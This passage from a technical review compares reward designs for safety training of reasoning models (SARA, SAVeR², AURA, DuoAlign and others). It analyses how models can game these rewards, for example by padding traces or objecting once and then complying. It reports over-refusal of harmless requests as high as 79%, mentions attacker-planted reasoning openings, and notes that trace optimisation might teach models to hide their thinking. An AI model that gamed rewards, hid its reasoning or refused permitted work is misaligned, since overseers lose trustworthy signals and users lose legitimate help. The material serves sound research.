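Here N is the number of sentences in the trace and k is the number of sentences before the first safety-aware one. In a trace of 20 sentences, R_SA is 1 if that sentence is the first, 0.5 if it is the eleventh, and 0.05 if it is the last. If the trace has no safety-aware sentence, R_SA is 0. For harmless requests, the reward depends only on whether the answer refuses unnecessarily.

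For the four responses to the flatmate request, suppose that R_cot and R_SA are both 0.9 for the safe traces, while R_cot is 0.2 and R_SA is 0 for the harmful ones. Safe answers score 1 and harmful answers score 0.

| Response | Points for the trace | Points for the answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: safe trace, refusal | 0.405 | 0.5 | 0.905 | +1.41 |
| B: harmful trace, refusal | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +0.15 |
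| C: harmful trace, harmful answer | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1.41 |
| D: safe trace, harmful answer | 0.405 | 0 | 0.405 | −0.15 |

Training still slightly reinforces B, including its plan for taking the phone, but much less than with an answer-only reward, which gave B an advantage of +1. With these answer scores, D can never earn more than B, because even a perfect trace is worth only 0.5.

The difference is larger when all four responses refuse. If two have safe traces and two have harmful ones, the rewards are 0.905 and 0.5, and the advantages are +1 and −1 instead of zero. As with any scalar reward, the −1 also penalizes the refusals that follow the harmful traces.

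The reward is stricter than DSAR on harmful traces that recover at the end. In the trace about the phone, the objection comes in the last sentence. If that trace had three sentences and an R_cot of 0.2, it would earn 0.03 of the possible 0.5 points, although DSAR would count it as safe.

A model could increase R_SA by writing longer traces instead of objecting earlier, a weakness similar to that of averaged step scores in mathematics. If the model objects in the sixth of ten sentences, R_SA is 0.5. Adding 40 more sentences after the objection raises it to 0.9. Comparing trace lengths before and after training would show whether the model lengthens its traces.

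### Results on two models

Zhou and colleagues trained DS-Qwen3-8B and DS-Qwen2-14B on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless requests. Both methods used flawed openings for half of these requests, so the main difference was the reward. The attacked requests came from StrongREJECT and the ordinary ones from SafeChain.

| Model and training | Attacked: safety-aware traces | Attacked: safe answers | Attacked: DSAR | Ordinary: safety-aware traces | Ordinary: safe answers | Ordinary: DSAR |
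|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, original | 53.4% | 87.9% | 33.2% | 56.6% | 79.8% | 15.0% |
| 8B, RECAP | 57.8% | 99.4% | 29.1% | 71.0% | 98.8% | 3.7% |
| 8B, SARA | 75.1% | 97.4% | 14.7% | 72.8% | 95.4% | 3.6% |
| 14B, original | 32.9% | 53.7% | 25.6% | 33.8% | 64.0% | 20.2% |
| 14B, RECAP | 70.9% | 99.0% | 19.5% | 75.8% | 96.6% | 4.2% |
| 14B, SARA | 77.0% | 95.9% | 15.3% | 80.4% | 95.0% | 5.4% |

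SARA's clearest success was on the smaller model under attack, where it halved RECAP's mismatch rate. In one example, a user asks how to sabotage an airliner's navigation system, and an attacker supplies the opening of the model's reasoning, which starts to plan the sabotage. The RECAP model continued the plan to the end of its trace and then gave a safe answer. The SARA model continued it briefly, then wrote that the ideas were illegal and harmful, and refused.

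On ordinary requests, the two methods produced similar traces. For the 8B model, their shares of safety-aware traces differed by 1.8 percentage points, or nine responses out of 500. But SARA's answers were less safe than RECAP's in all four comparisons. On ordinary requests, the 8B model gave 23 harmful answers after SARA and 6 after RECAP. This is a drawback because the answer is what most users see and act on.

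SARA also reduced over-refusal in the smaller model. On OR-Bench-hard, a set of about 1,000 difficult but harmless requests, the 8B model gave helpful answers 91.2% of the time, compared with 67.0% after RECAP. SARA does not grade the reasoning on harmless requests, so its reward for reasoning can only have contributed indirectly to this improvement. The 14B model was already helpful on 97.8% of these requests, and SARA lowered this to 96.8%. Scores on mathematics and general knowledge hardly changed.

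### How much the answer-only reward achieved

The flawed openings also affect the traces, which complicates the comparison, so Zhou and colleagues trained both models without them. These runs are the cleanest test of the reward because RECAP without its flawed openings is plain answer-only training. The next table shows how much of SARA's improvement in safety-aware traces the answer-only reward achieved in these runs.

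| Model | Flawed openings in training | Ordinary requests | Attacked requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | Yes | 89% | 20% |
| 8B | No | 57% | None |
| 14B | Yes | 90% | 86% |
| 14B | No | 85% | 48% |

On ordinary requests, an answer-only reward produced more than half of the improvement in every case, and usually most of it. This is unsurprising given the large gap between refusal rates after safe and harmful traces. But the main results understate what a trace reward can do, because flawed openings reduced SARA's effect on ordinary requests. Without flawed openings, 89.0% of the 8B model's traces were safety-aware after SARA, compared with 75.2% after answer-only training.

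This difference came from traces that were harmless in wording but never objected to the request. Answer-only training cut the 8B model's DSAR on ordinary requests from 15.0% to 1.2%, slightly below SARA's 2.0%, so almost all the traces counted as safe. Yet a quarter of them had no safety-aware sentence. The published rates imply that 23% to 24% of traces were harmless but never objected, compared with 7% to 11% after SARA. Many of these are probably risk-blind. On ordinary requests, the answer-only reward removed most of the harmful reasoning but left much of the risk-blind reasoning in place.

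Attacked requests gave a very different result. DSAR and the rate of harmful answers together limit how many responses can have had a harmful trace before a safe answer:

| Training | 8B, attacked | 14B, attacked |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.1–33.2% | 0–25.6% |
| Answer-only | 35.3–35.5% | 27.2–34.5% |
| RECAP, with flawed openings | 28.5–29.1% | 18.5–19.5% |
| SARA, with flawed openings | 12.1–14.7% | 11.2–15.3% |

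Plain answer-only training made this kind of mismatch more common in both models. The answers became much safer but the traces did not improve as much, so many harmful traces that would once have led to harmful answers now ended in refusals. This is the result to expect from the gradient when a model learns to refuse after harmful reasoning instead of avoiding the reasoning. RECAP's flawed openings limited the mismatch, and SARA reduced it further.

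### Which part of the reward matters

Zhou and colleagues also trained the 8B model with separate parts of SARA's reward, keeping the flawed openings.

| Reward | Attacked: safety-aware traces | Attacked: safe answers | Attacked: DSAR | Ordinary: safety-aware traces | Ordinary: safe answers | Ordinary: DSAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R_ans only (RECAP) | 57.8% | 99.4% | 29.1% | 71.0% | 98.8% | 3.7% |
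| R_cot only | 64.2% | 99.4% | 15.6% | 65.4% | 97.4% | 4.0% |
| R_SA only | 71.6% | 93.3% | 18.5% | 71.4% | 87.4% | 8.2% |
| Full SARA reward | 75.1% | 97.4% | 14.7% | 72.8% | 95.4% | 3.6% |

With R_cot, the grader never scored the answers to harmful requests, yet under attack they were as safe as after RECAP. Teaching the model to reason safely was enough to make it answer safely. R_cot also achieved nearly all of SARA's reduction in mismatches under attack, with two percentage points more safe answers. A developer who cares mainly about harmful text could reasonably prefer it to the full reward.

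Using R_SA alone gave the worst results for the answers. A model can earn the full score by objecting in the first sentence and then carrying on with the request, because the reward doesn't depend on the rest of the response. On ordinary requests, directly rewarding safety-aware sentences produced hardly more of them than rewarding safe answers did (71.4% compared with 71.0%).

### How far to trust the comparison

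The judge that finds safety-aware sentences for SARA's reward also counts them in the evaluation. SARA could therefore have learned to produce phrases that this judge counts as safety-aware, without reasoning any better. Zhou and colleagues tested this with two judges not used in training, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen2.5-32B. Under attack, SARA's lead over RECAP on the 8B model was 15.3 and 18.2 percentage points, close to the original 17.3. On ordinary requests, SARA led by 3.0 points with one judge and trailed by 2.8 with the other, so neither method has a clear lead there.

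These checks make a simple trick unlikely, but all three judges are language models, so the same wording might mislead them all. Three people also labelled the 100 responses from DS-Qwen2-14B. The sentence judge's label matched their majority label in 93 cases, and the full procedure assigned the right kind of match or mismatch in 92. That sample contained only 18 predicted mismatches, and 76% of its answers were safe, compared with 61% in the full test. People would need to label traces from the SARA models to find out whether training had led those models to write reasoning that the judge mislabels.

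The results also depend on very few training runs. The reported total of 22 GPU hours, at five or six hours per run, is enough for one run of each method on each model. Differences of a few percentage points could easily come from chance in training.

RECAP may also have been at a disadvantage because Zhou and colleagues sampled four responses per request, whereas Peng and colleagues sampled 16. If rewards were pass/fail and the model refused each request 80% of the time, a group of four would contain both outcomes 59% of the time, compared with 97% for a group of 16. The actual scores were continuous, so RECAP could still learn from small differences between refusals, but a smaller group probably hurts an answer-only reward more than one that also varies with the trace.

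### What the hidden states can and cannot explain

To look for the cause of mismatches, Zhou and colleagues recorded hidden states (the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text) in three models. They did this for harmful and harmless requests, once just before the trace and once just before the answer. The two kinds of request were much easier to tell apart before the answer. In DS-Qwen2-14B, for example, the distance between the centres of the two groups in a two-dimensional projection rose from 8.5 to 59.1. The researchers' likely explanation is that answer-only rewards concentrate a model's ability to distinguish harmful from harmless requests at the answer stage.

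This comparison does not isolate the effect of the reward. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) notes that two of the three models learned by imitating DeepSeek-R1. DeepSeek-R1's safety grader read the trace as well as the answer, so these two models are poor examples of answer-only training. The third, gpt-oss-20b, had the same pattern in its hidden states but almost no mismatches.

The second recording is artificial too, because the researchers made the model answer without reasoning first. It cannot show how the model represents a request after a real trace. A simpler explanation for the pattern is that many traces start similarly whatever the request, while the first words of an answer depend on whether the model is about to refuse. Comparing the hidden states of the RECAP and SARA models would be a more direct test.

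The results for gpt-oss-20b are harder to reconcile with the idea that safe traces require a trace reward. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that the company did not directly optimize the traces, partly because doing so could teach models to hide their thinking. Yet gpt-oss-20b had the lowest DSAR of the five models in every test.

The model did learn about safety in other ways. The company used a method described in OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024), which teaches models the text of OpenAI's safety rules and trains them to reason about those rules before answering. Training starts with imitation, to give the model "a strong prior for safe reasoning", in OpenAI's words as quoted by thezvi in *On Deliberative Alignment*, and then moves to reinforcement learning. A developer can therefore use examples to shape the reasoning traces while leaving the traces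 out of the reward.

Training on safety examples alone does not always make a model's reasoning safer. Zhou and colleagues also tested three methods that train on curated safety examples without reinforcement learning. Under attack, all three lowered the share of the 8B model's traces that were safety-aware, from 53.4% to between 23.6% and 35.5%.

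## SAVeR²: one safety score compared with four

SARA improved traces partly because its grader read them. But a grader that reads the whole response can still lose information if it returns only one verdict. Sun and colleagues argue that a single safety score is too coarse for a response with two parts and encourages reward hacking. In their method, SAVeR², a judge scores four qualities separately. Models trained this way identified risks in their traces far more often than models trained with one safety score, but the training also differed in other ways.

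### How the judge scores a response

| Score | What it rewards | What the guideline contains |
|---|---|---|
| Safety reasoning | A trace that explicitly assesses the safety of the request | What a safe trace should cover for this request |
| Non-maliciousness | A trace and answer without harmful content | Harmful content that a response might include |
| Consistency | A trace and answer that agree | No guideline |
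| Usefulness | A refusal that also offers constructive advice | Safe and helpful advice for this request |

Before training, a separate language model writes the guidelines for each request. For the flatmate request, the safety reasoning guideline might list the invasion of privacy and the unauthorised use of the phone. GPT-4o then gives the response four scores between 0 and 1.

For safety reasoning, GPT-4o is instructed to give 0.5 points if the trace analyses every key risk on the list and 0.5 if it contains nothing harmful. The trace that mentions only phone menus and none of the risks would get 0.5. For consistency, GPT-4o gives 0.4 points if the answer follows from the trace, 0.3 if the answer adds no new information or reasons, and 0.3 if the safety decision is the same in the trace and the answer.

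The paper's main text applies the non-maliciousness score to both the trace and the answer, but its printed instructions give the judge only the answer. If Sun and colleagues trained with these instructions, the penalty for a harmful trace before a good refusal could be as little as half a point out of four.

The guidelines made the judge more accurate. GPT-4o's scores differed from human scores by an average of 0.10 with guidelines and 0.16 without them.

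### Four scores added into one

SAVeR² adds the four scores, with equal weights by default:

$$R = R_{\text{reasoning}} + R_{\text{non-malicious}} + R_{\text{consistent}} + R_{\text{useful}}$$

GRPO receives only this total, so very different responses can tie. Suppose a model writes two refusals to the flatmate request, and the judge follows the printed instructions:

| | Response E | Response F |
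|---|---|---|
| Trace | Names the privacy risk but also plans how to take the phone | Names the privacy risk and contains no plan |
| Answer | Refusal with good advice | Refusal with thin advice |
| Safety reasoning | 0.5 | 1 |
| Non-maliciousness | 1 | 1 |
| Consistency | 1 | 1 |
| Usefulness | 1 | 0.5 |
| Total | 3.5 | 3.5 |

If the other two responses in the group total 2 each, the mean is 2.75 and the standard deviation is 0.75, so E and F both have an advantage of +1. Training therefore reinforces E's plan as strongly as F's harmless trace. If the judge also checked the trace for non-maliciousness and took off half a point, E would total 3, the same as a safe trace followed by a refusal with no advice.

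GDPO, the method from Liu and colleagues, can break many such ties. But *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) argues that GDPO still combines the rewards before updating the model, so conflicting goals can interfere with each other.

Adding four scores has an advantage over a safe-or-unsafe verdict because the totals can differ even when every response in a group is a refusal. One trace may cover more risks than another, so training can continue to improve the traces after the answers have become safe.

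### Safer answers with and without better risk analysis

Sun and colleagues trained three small DeepSeek-R1 models and tested them on BSA, the benchmark from *Beyond Safe Answers*. Each cell gives the percentage of safe answers (Safe@1), then the percentage of traces in which the model identifies all the risks correctly (Think@1). PPO is the older method that GRPO simplifies.

| Training | 1.5B | 7B | 14B |
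|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.00 / 11.00 | 71.75 / 24.62 | 85.12 / 38.38 |
| GRPO, one safety score | 93.00 / 26.62 | 98.75 / 27.25 | 99.88 / 40.88 |
| PPO, one safety score | 94.75 / 23.38 | 97.38 / 46.00 | 98.25 / 12.25 |
| SAVeR² | 95.75 / 30.63 | 98.88 / 77.92 | 99.75 / 76.25 |

At 14B, GRPO with one score made almost every answer safe but hardly changed how often the traces identified the risks. At least 59% of its responses gave a safe answer after a trace that got the risks wrong, compared with at least 23.5% for SAVeR². Judged on answers alone, GRPO would have ranked slightly higher than SAVeR².

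Training on a single score can have very different effects on the trace. PPO nearly doubled Think@1 for the 7B model but cut it by more than two thirds for the 14B model. Some of this difference may be chance, since the table gives only one result for each method and size.

At 1.5B, SAVeR² gained little over GRPO. RealSafe-R1, which learns by imitating curated safety examples, did slightly better, with a Think@1 of 31.13%. A model this small may be unable to analyse several risks at once, however the reward is designed.

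The published 7B result for SAVeR² is slightly inconsistent. Its Think@1 is listed as 77.92%, but its combined BSA score, which is weighted towards Think@1, corresponds to a Think@1 of about 72.5%. Both figures are far above the single-score results.

Sun and colleagues also trained the full 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 on 15,000 prompts. Its Think@1 rose from 37.98% to 72.99%, and the share of requests for which every sampled trace identified the risks rose from 16.20% to 53.60%. Safe@1 rose from 94.63% to 98.80%. They did not train a single-score version at this size, so the result shows that the whole method works on a very large model, but not how much of the improvement came from using four scores instead of one.

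### Whether the single-score judge read the trace

The meaning of the comparison depends on what the baselines' judge read. Sun and colleagues describe the baselines' reward as one signal for whether the response is safe, but they don't print the judge's instructions. In their introduction, they say existing rewards of this type cover both the trace and the answer.

A related paper, *DeShortcut-Align* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), prints the instructions for its GRPO and PPO judge, which reads both the reasoning trace and the answer. The judge gives half a point for a trace without unsafe content and half a point for a safe answer. If the trace does not analyse the question, the total is zero.

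The two papers share several authors, and their GRPO models have identical scores on four tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge, at both 7B and 14B. The models are therefore probably the same, although their safety scores differ. On WildJailbreak, for example, the 7B model gave safe answers 99.2% of the time in one paper and 100% in the other.

If so, the baselines' judge did read the trace, so answer-only rewards don't explain their low Think@1. It isn't a clean case of losing information by merging scores either, because the baselines' judge had no list of risks to look for. A trace could overlook most of the risks and still earn full marks. SAVeR²'s judge had such a list, and BSA also checks traces against a list of risks. Unlike the baselines, SAVeR² therefore rewarded something very close to what the test measures.

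This difference in criteria probably explains much of the gain. A single score that required the same risk analysis might have done nearly as well. The improvement does extend beyond BSA. On MoReBench, a moral reasoning test unlike the training tasks, the 7B model scored 74.6, compared with 69.2 for STAR-1, a model trained on curated safety examples. Sun and colleagues did not report a single-score model's result on that test.

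### What each part of SAVeR² contributes

In the 7B ablations, Sun and colleagues removed one part of the method at a time. The results give some idea of which parts mattered. The BSA column shows the combined score.

| Version | BSA | WildJailbreak: safe answers | StrongREJECT: safe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SAVeR² | 78.01 | 98.40% | 99.57% |
| Without safety reasoning score | 52.13 | 89.60% | 93.72% |
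| Without non-maliciousness score | 46.07 | 66.40% | 78.17% |
| Without consistency score | 47.85 | 93.20% | 92.76% |
| Without general reasoning data | 61.92 | 99.20% | 98.29% |
| Without gradient projection | 68.66 | 97.20% | 98.93% |
| GRPO, one score | 36.93 | 99.20% | 93.18% |
| PPO, one score | 54.91 | 98.40% | 97.76% |

Removing the non-maliciousness score harmed the answers most. This fits the printed instructions, where that score is the main check on whether the answer is safe.

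Surprisingly, the consistency score affected BSA more than the score that directly rewards risk analysis did. This may be because a good refusal explains what is wrong with the request. The consistency score penalises reasons that appear only in the answer, so the model has to work them out in the trace.

PPO with one score did better on BSA than any SAVeR² version that lacked one of these three scores, so more scores were not always better. Removing the general reasoning data lowered the BSA result by 16 points, and removing the gradient projection lowered it by 9. Neither is a safety score, and a single-score method could use both.

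Three other parts of the method could also have helped:

- **Warm-up:** Before reinforcement learning, the model imitates 100 examples that assess the request, identify and justify the risk, refuse, and suggest something safer. The published results for fine-tuning alone, which appear to be for this stage, account for about three quarters of SAVeR²'s gain in Think@1 at 1.5B, but only 11% at 7B and 3% at 14B. The warm-up may still have helped the larger models start well. In a test at 1.5B, the training reward after 20 steps was 0.75 with the warm-up and 0.42 without it.
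- **Data selection:** SAVeR² discards the easiest tenth of the prompts, on which the model already scores well, and mostly samples prompts of medium difficulty. This keeps more groups with different rewards. With randomly chosen prompts, training failed to converge.
- **Guidelines:** These made the scores more accurate, but Sun and colleagues did not report a model trained without them.

The amount of training data probably differed too. If the GRPO baselines are the models from *DeShortcut-Align*, the 7B baseline was trained on at most 620 prompts, while SAVeR² used 2,000 for its 7B model.

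An experiment to isolate the effect of separate scoring would keep the warm-up, prompts and guidelines the same and ask one judge for a single overall score based on all four criteria. Sun and colleagues did not run this experiment, so although their results are good evidence that asking a judge to check the risk analysis improves it, they are weak evidence that four scores are better than one.

### Refusing harmless requests

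Safety training has a cost that BSA does not measure well. The 7B SAVeR² model refused an average of 47.67% of harmless requests in three tests, compared with 4.67% for the original model. This version's safety scores match those in the main results, so the model with the excellent risk analysis is apparently also the one that turned away almost half of these users. (The requests are deliberately difficult, with words or topics that resemble those of harmful ones, so the rate in ordinary use should be much lower.)

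Sun and colleagues reduced this over-refusal by adding harmless requests to the training data. For these, the judge rewards a trace that concludes the request is safe, an answer that agrees with the trace, and correct and helpful content. Over-refusal fell to 22.33%, while the average share of safe answers on WildJailbreak and StrongREJECT fell from 98.99% to 96.05%. That seems a good tradeoff for most uses. But there is no BSA result for this version, so its risk analysis may have improved or worsened.

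Single-score training can cause even more over-refusal. In Liu, Sun and colleagues' tests on samples from the same three collections, 7B models refused 74.33% of harmless requests after GRPO and 79.33% after PPO. Over-refusal kept rising during training even after the reward had almost reached its maximum. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to refuse whenever a prompt contained certain sensitive words, which earns a high reward on harmful prompts.

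One remedy for over-refusal was to find the words that most affected refusals and write harmless requests containing them. Together with a second change that made the model less dependent on the formatting around a prompt, these requests cut over-refusal after GRPO from 74.33% to 31.00%. Without them, it fell only to 70.00%. The judge returned one score throughout, so the reduction came from the training data and did not require four scores.

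The increase in over-refusal also varies between models. In the GRPO runs by Chen and colleagues, over-refusal on XSTest, one of the three collections above, rose from 0.4% to 25.6% in an 8B DeepSeek model but stayed at 0.8% in Qwen3-4B. Their method, Beacon, kept the DeepSeek model at 0.4%. It uses different rewards for harmful and harmless prompts, and applies the penalty for drifting from the reference copy only to the harmless ones.

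A model that rarely refuses harmless requests can still be unsafe. In Sun and colleagues' tests, a 7B model trained on *SafeChain*, another set of curated examples, had an over-refusal rate of only 2% but gave safe answers to just 59% of harmful requests. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a paper on training models to decide whether a request is safe before they start to reason, found the same weakness in SafeChain and the opposite one in R2D, a method that refused most harmful requests but also many more harmless ones.

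### Protecting general reasoning

Safety training can also make a model worse at mathematics, programming and other tasks. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) calls this loss the safety tax. In *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026), fine-tuning a 7B model on safety examples cut its average reasoning accuracy from 57.8% to between 18.5% and 40.7%, depending on the examples.

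SAVeR² tries to prevent this by training on safety and general reasoning problems together and computing a separate gradient for each. Call them g_s and g_r. If their inner product is negative, the safety update would make the model worse at the reasoning problems. SAVeR² then removes the conflicting part:

$$\tilde{g}_s = g_s - \frac{\min(0, \langle g_s, g_r \rangle)}{\lVert g_r \rVert^2}\, g_r$$

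For example, let the reasoning gradient g_r be (1, 0) and the safety gradient g_s be (−3, 4). Their inner product is −3, so the corrected safety gradient is (0, 4). The correction removes the part that opposes the reasoning gradient and reduces the safety gradient's length from 5 to 4. If the inner product is zero or positive, the safety gradient stays the same. In either case, the model trains on the sum of the resulting safety gradient and a weighted reasoning gradient.

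SAVeR² computes separate gradients for safety and general reasoning, but it adds the four safety scores together before computing the safety gradient. The projection therefore cannot resolve conflicts among those scores, such as one between a harmless trace and a useful answer.

Sun and colleagues prove that, to first order, the corrected update does not harm reasoning, which means the guarantee holds for very small steps. For real steps, they bound the possible loss by a sum that grows with the square of the learning rate. The guarantee also depends on which reasoning problems go into g_r. To preserve more of the safety gradient, SAVeR² keeps the problems that conflict with it least and drops the rest, including those the safety update would harm most.

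The protection worked fairly well. Across five tests of mathematics, coding and knowledge, the 7B model's average fell from 65.50% to 64.82% with SAVeR², compared with 61.75% after single-score GRPO and 62.10% after PPO. The 14B model's average rose slightly, from 73.35% to 73.84%. But the 7B model became clearly worse at programming. On LiveCodeBench, a set of 166 competition problems, it solved ten fewer problems, and its accuracy fell from 39.76% to 33.73%, slightly lower than after GRPO.

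## AURA, DuoAlign and CRAFT: scoring steps, tokens and hidden states

SAVeR² uses a judge to give four scores but still assigns the whole response a single reward. Three other methods use finer signals. AURA scores each reasoning step, DuoAlign rewards the reasoning trace and the answer separately, and CRAFT computes a safety score from the model's hidden states. Of the three, only DuoAlign can penalize a harmful trace without also penalizing the refusal that follows it.

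### AURA: two labels for every step

Adak, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *AURA*, a paper from the AAAI conference, built a process reward model for dangers that depend on the situation. Replying to a friend's text message is harmless, for example, but not while driving. They created the training data in four stages:

1. A language model expanded short descriptions into 2,550 scenes of about 250 words, each with at least two human activities.
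2. It wrote 7,506 questions about the scenes. Some have an ordinary purpose, such as how a driver can adjust the radio. Others aim at damage or injury, such as how to make a horse throw its rider.
3. It wrote about two reasoning traces per question, 15,011 in all, with up to seven steps each.
4. GPT-4o gave each step two labels, one for whether it follows from the earlier steps and one for whether it is dangerous.

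The paper's introduction calls the 15,011 traces "steps", but they contain about 104,000 steps and 208,862 labels.

People checked a sample of 150 responses, but they judged each response as a whole. Their most common verdict was "safe and helpful", whereas GPT-4o had marked 45% of all steps as dangerous. GPT-4o's labelling instructions, which were to mark any step that "introduces or implies a risk", help to explain the difference. They appear in the extended version of the paper, *AURA* (2025). In one labelled example, about what happens if someone trips on an extension cord while carrying a heavy load, five of the seven steps count as dangerous, including the remark that a cord can be a tripping hazard. The label therefore covers warnings about danger as well as steps that create it. SARA, by contrast, rewards a trace for recognising the harm early.

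Adak and colleagues trained AffordRanker, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, on these labels. On a balanced test set, its F1 score for safety was 0.82. The better of two graders trained on human safety preferences reached 0.65, and four process reward models built for general or mathematical reasoning reached at most 0.37. A grader that can find wrong steps therefore does not necessarily find dangerous ones. However, GPT-4o also produced the test labels, so the 0.82 measures agreement with GPT-4o.

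AffordRanker was least reliable in the middle of a trace. Its F1 score was 0.94 on the first step and 0.93 on the last, but about 0.73 to 0.76 on steps two to four. It failed to flag "hiking on the exposed ridges during a thunderstorm" as dangerous, and it approved fluent advice on football tactics for players exposed to lightning. On questions about physical harm, it was wrong more than 28% of the time.

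### Choosing the best of eight responses

AURA uses these scores only when a model generates a response. The model first writes two responses, criticises them and writes an improved answer. With all of this in its prompt, it then writes up to eight new responses. AffordRanker scores every step for coherence and safety, and a program picks the response with the highest average total.

Adding the coherence and safety scores can hide a dangerous step. Suppose each step can earn one point for each. A seven-step trace that is fully coherent but contains one dangerous step averages 13/7, or 1.86. A harmless seven-step trace with two incoherent steps averages 12/7, or 1.71, so the program would choose the dangerous one.

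The extended version separates the effect of the step scores from that of the self-criticism. These are averages over five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters:

| Method | Safe responses | Successful attacks, own test | Successful attacks, CoSafe | Successful attacks, STREAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original models | 22% | 42% | 17% | 18% |
| Step scores only | 26% | 35% | 13% | 14% |
| Self-criticism only | 38% | 28% | 10% | 11% |
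| Both | 65% | 24% | 9% | 10% |

A response counts as safe in the first column if a judge finds it at least as safe as the reference traces. The step scores raised the share of safe responses by only 4 percentage points by themselves but by 27 after self-criticism, probably because a grader can only choose among the responses it gets, and the original models wrote few safe ones. On CoSafe and STREAM, which other researchers created, self-criticism accounted for most of the drop in successful attacks, and adding the step scores lowered the rate by just one more percentage point.

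Adak and colleagues never used AffordRanker as a training reward, so their results cannot show whether a model trained on its scores would reason more safely or just learn to exploit them. Choosing among eight responses is a much weaker test of a grader than thousands of training updates, as experience with mathematical step graders showed.

*SFCoT* (Pan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also works at generation time, but scores each thought as the model writes it. The score gives 30% weight to a forbidden-word check, 50% to a small model's assessment of the thought's meaning, and 20% to the thought's role in the wider reasoning. The system stops the reasoning if a thought is clearly unsafe. If a thought is doubtful, the system scores several paraphrases and rewrites the thought when the scores vary widely.

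On 195 jailbreaks against Qwen3-8B, this reduced successful attacks from 115 to 24, while a filter on the final output left 88. But the model's average on three tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming also fell from 78.8% to 71.9%, so the system probably interrupts a lot of harmless reasoning. The weights are also a concern, because a thought that is dangerous only because of what came before it could lose just the 20% for context and still score 0.8.

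### DuoAlign: −0.4 for the trace and +0.6 for the answer

DuoAlign, from *One Model, Two Modes* (November 2026), is a training method for vision-language models, which take images as well as text. The paper's three models can answer directly or reason first. On USB-Hard, a set of difficult harmful requests, they gave harmful answers 14 to 22 percentage points more often when they reasoned.

For each request, the model writes four responses with reasoning and four without. A safe answer earns +0.6 and a harmful one −1. For a response with reasoning, let r be the answer's reward and let J be 1 if the judge finds anything harmful in the trace or the answer. The reward for the trace is then

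$$r^z = \max(r - J,\; -1)$$

When a harmful trace precedes a safe answer, the trace gets 0.6 − 1 = −0.4 and the answer keeps its +0.6.

A summed reward would give this response +0.2, and training would reinforce or suppress the trace and the refusal together. DuoAlign instead calculates separate advantages for the trace and the answer. It subtracts the average trace reward from the trace's reward and the average answer reward from the answer's, then divides both differences by the standard deviation of the answer rewards in both modes.

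Here are the advantages for the four responses to the flatmate request, assuming that half of the direct answers are refusals as well. (They leave out some further weighting.)

| Response | Trace reward | Answer reward | Trace advantage | Answer advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: safe trace, refusal | +0.6 | +0.6 | +1.31 | +1.00 |
| B: harmful trace, refusal | −0.4 | +0.6 | +0.06 | +1.00 |
| C: harmful trace, harmful answer | −1 | −1 | −0.69 | −1.00 |
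| D: safe trace, harmful answer | −1 | −1 | −0.69 | −1.00 |

B's refusal gets the same advantage as A's, but its trace gets almost none. The trace's advantage isn't negative, despite its reward of −0.4, because C and D score even lower. A weakness of the design is that a harmful answer sets both rewards to −1. D's trace is safe, but training discourages it as much as C's plan to take the phone.

DuoAlign works best when every answer is safe. Suppose two of the four reasoning responses are like A, two are like B, and all the direct answers are refusals, so the answers have an advantage of zero. The trace rewards are 0.6 and −0.4, with a mean of 0.1. DuoAlign subtracts the mean and, since the answer rewards do not vary, divides by its minimum of 0.1. This gives +5 and −5, which it limits to +3 and −3. Training then strongly discourages the harmful traces and, unlike with SARA's summed reward,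 neither encourages nor discourages the refusals.

DuoAlign assigns advantages to tokens, but every token in a trace gets the same value. A harmless opening sentence therefore gets the same penalty as the harmful plan that follows it.

### Learning from the safer mode

DuoAlign is also designed to learn from groups in which every reasoning response is unsafe, a case that concerned Chen and colleagues. It compares the reasoning responses with the direct answers whenever the direct answers score better on average. If all four reasoning responses are harmful and all four direct answers are safe, each reasoning response gets −1 instead of zero.

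This may help less than it seems to. Giving every response in a group the same extra −1 just shifts the baseline, which doesn't change the average gradient. In the paper's test on Qwen3.5-4B, removing the comparison raised the share of responses with harmful content only from 27.0% to 28.1%. Another version had the judge check the trace by itself and used a smaller penalty of 0.4. Slightly fewer of its responses had harmful content than with the full method (24.7%), but it balanced safety and helpfulness slightly less well.

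*SafeGRPO* (Rong, Huang and colleagues, 2025), by contrast, uses a summed reward. The model must state in its trace whether the image, the text and the combination are safe. Correct labels earn half of the reward, and a correct decision to help or refuse earns the other half. No grader reads the reasoning between the labels, so a model could plan how to take the phone, label the request unsafe, refuse and earn the full reward.

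Qwen3.5-4B was safe in both modes on 46.9% of the USB-Hard requests with SafeGRPO and 67.6% with DuoAlign. The benefit of separating the two rewards is clear from the arithmetic, but these experiments do not measure it, because the methods differ in many ways and the main ablations in *One Model, Two Modes* do not include a version of DuoAlign with one summed reward.

### Where DuoAlign's improvement came from

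The paper reports how often the trace or the answer contained harmful content on USB-Hard. It also reports how often each mode gave a harmful answer when the other did not, and these figures imply a rate of harmful answers after reasoning:

| Model | Harmful answers, before | Harmful trace or answer, before | Harmful answers, after | Harmful trace or answer, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 54.8% | 54.6% | 25.0% | 26.0% |
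| Qwen3.5-9B | 54.3% | 56.1% | 20.9% | 24.9% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 50.3% | 52.1% | 24.7% | 28.4% |

DuoAlign roughly halved the share of harmful responses, but almost all of that improvement came from safer answers. Subtracting the rate of harmful answers from the rate of harmful responses shows approximately how often only the trace was harmful. This difference ranged from −0.2 to 1.8 percentage points before training and from 1.0 to 4.0 afterwards. It can be slightly negative because the judge rates the answer and the whole response separately. With 384 requests, 4 points is about 15 responses, so the increase could be chance, but there is no sign that DuoAlign reduced the mismatch that its −0.4 reward targets.

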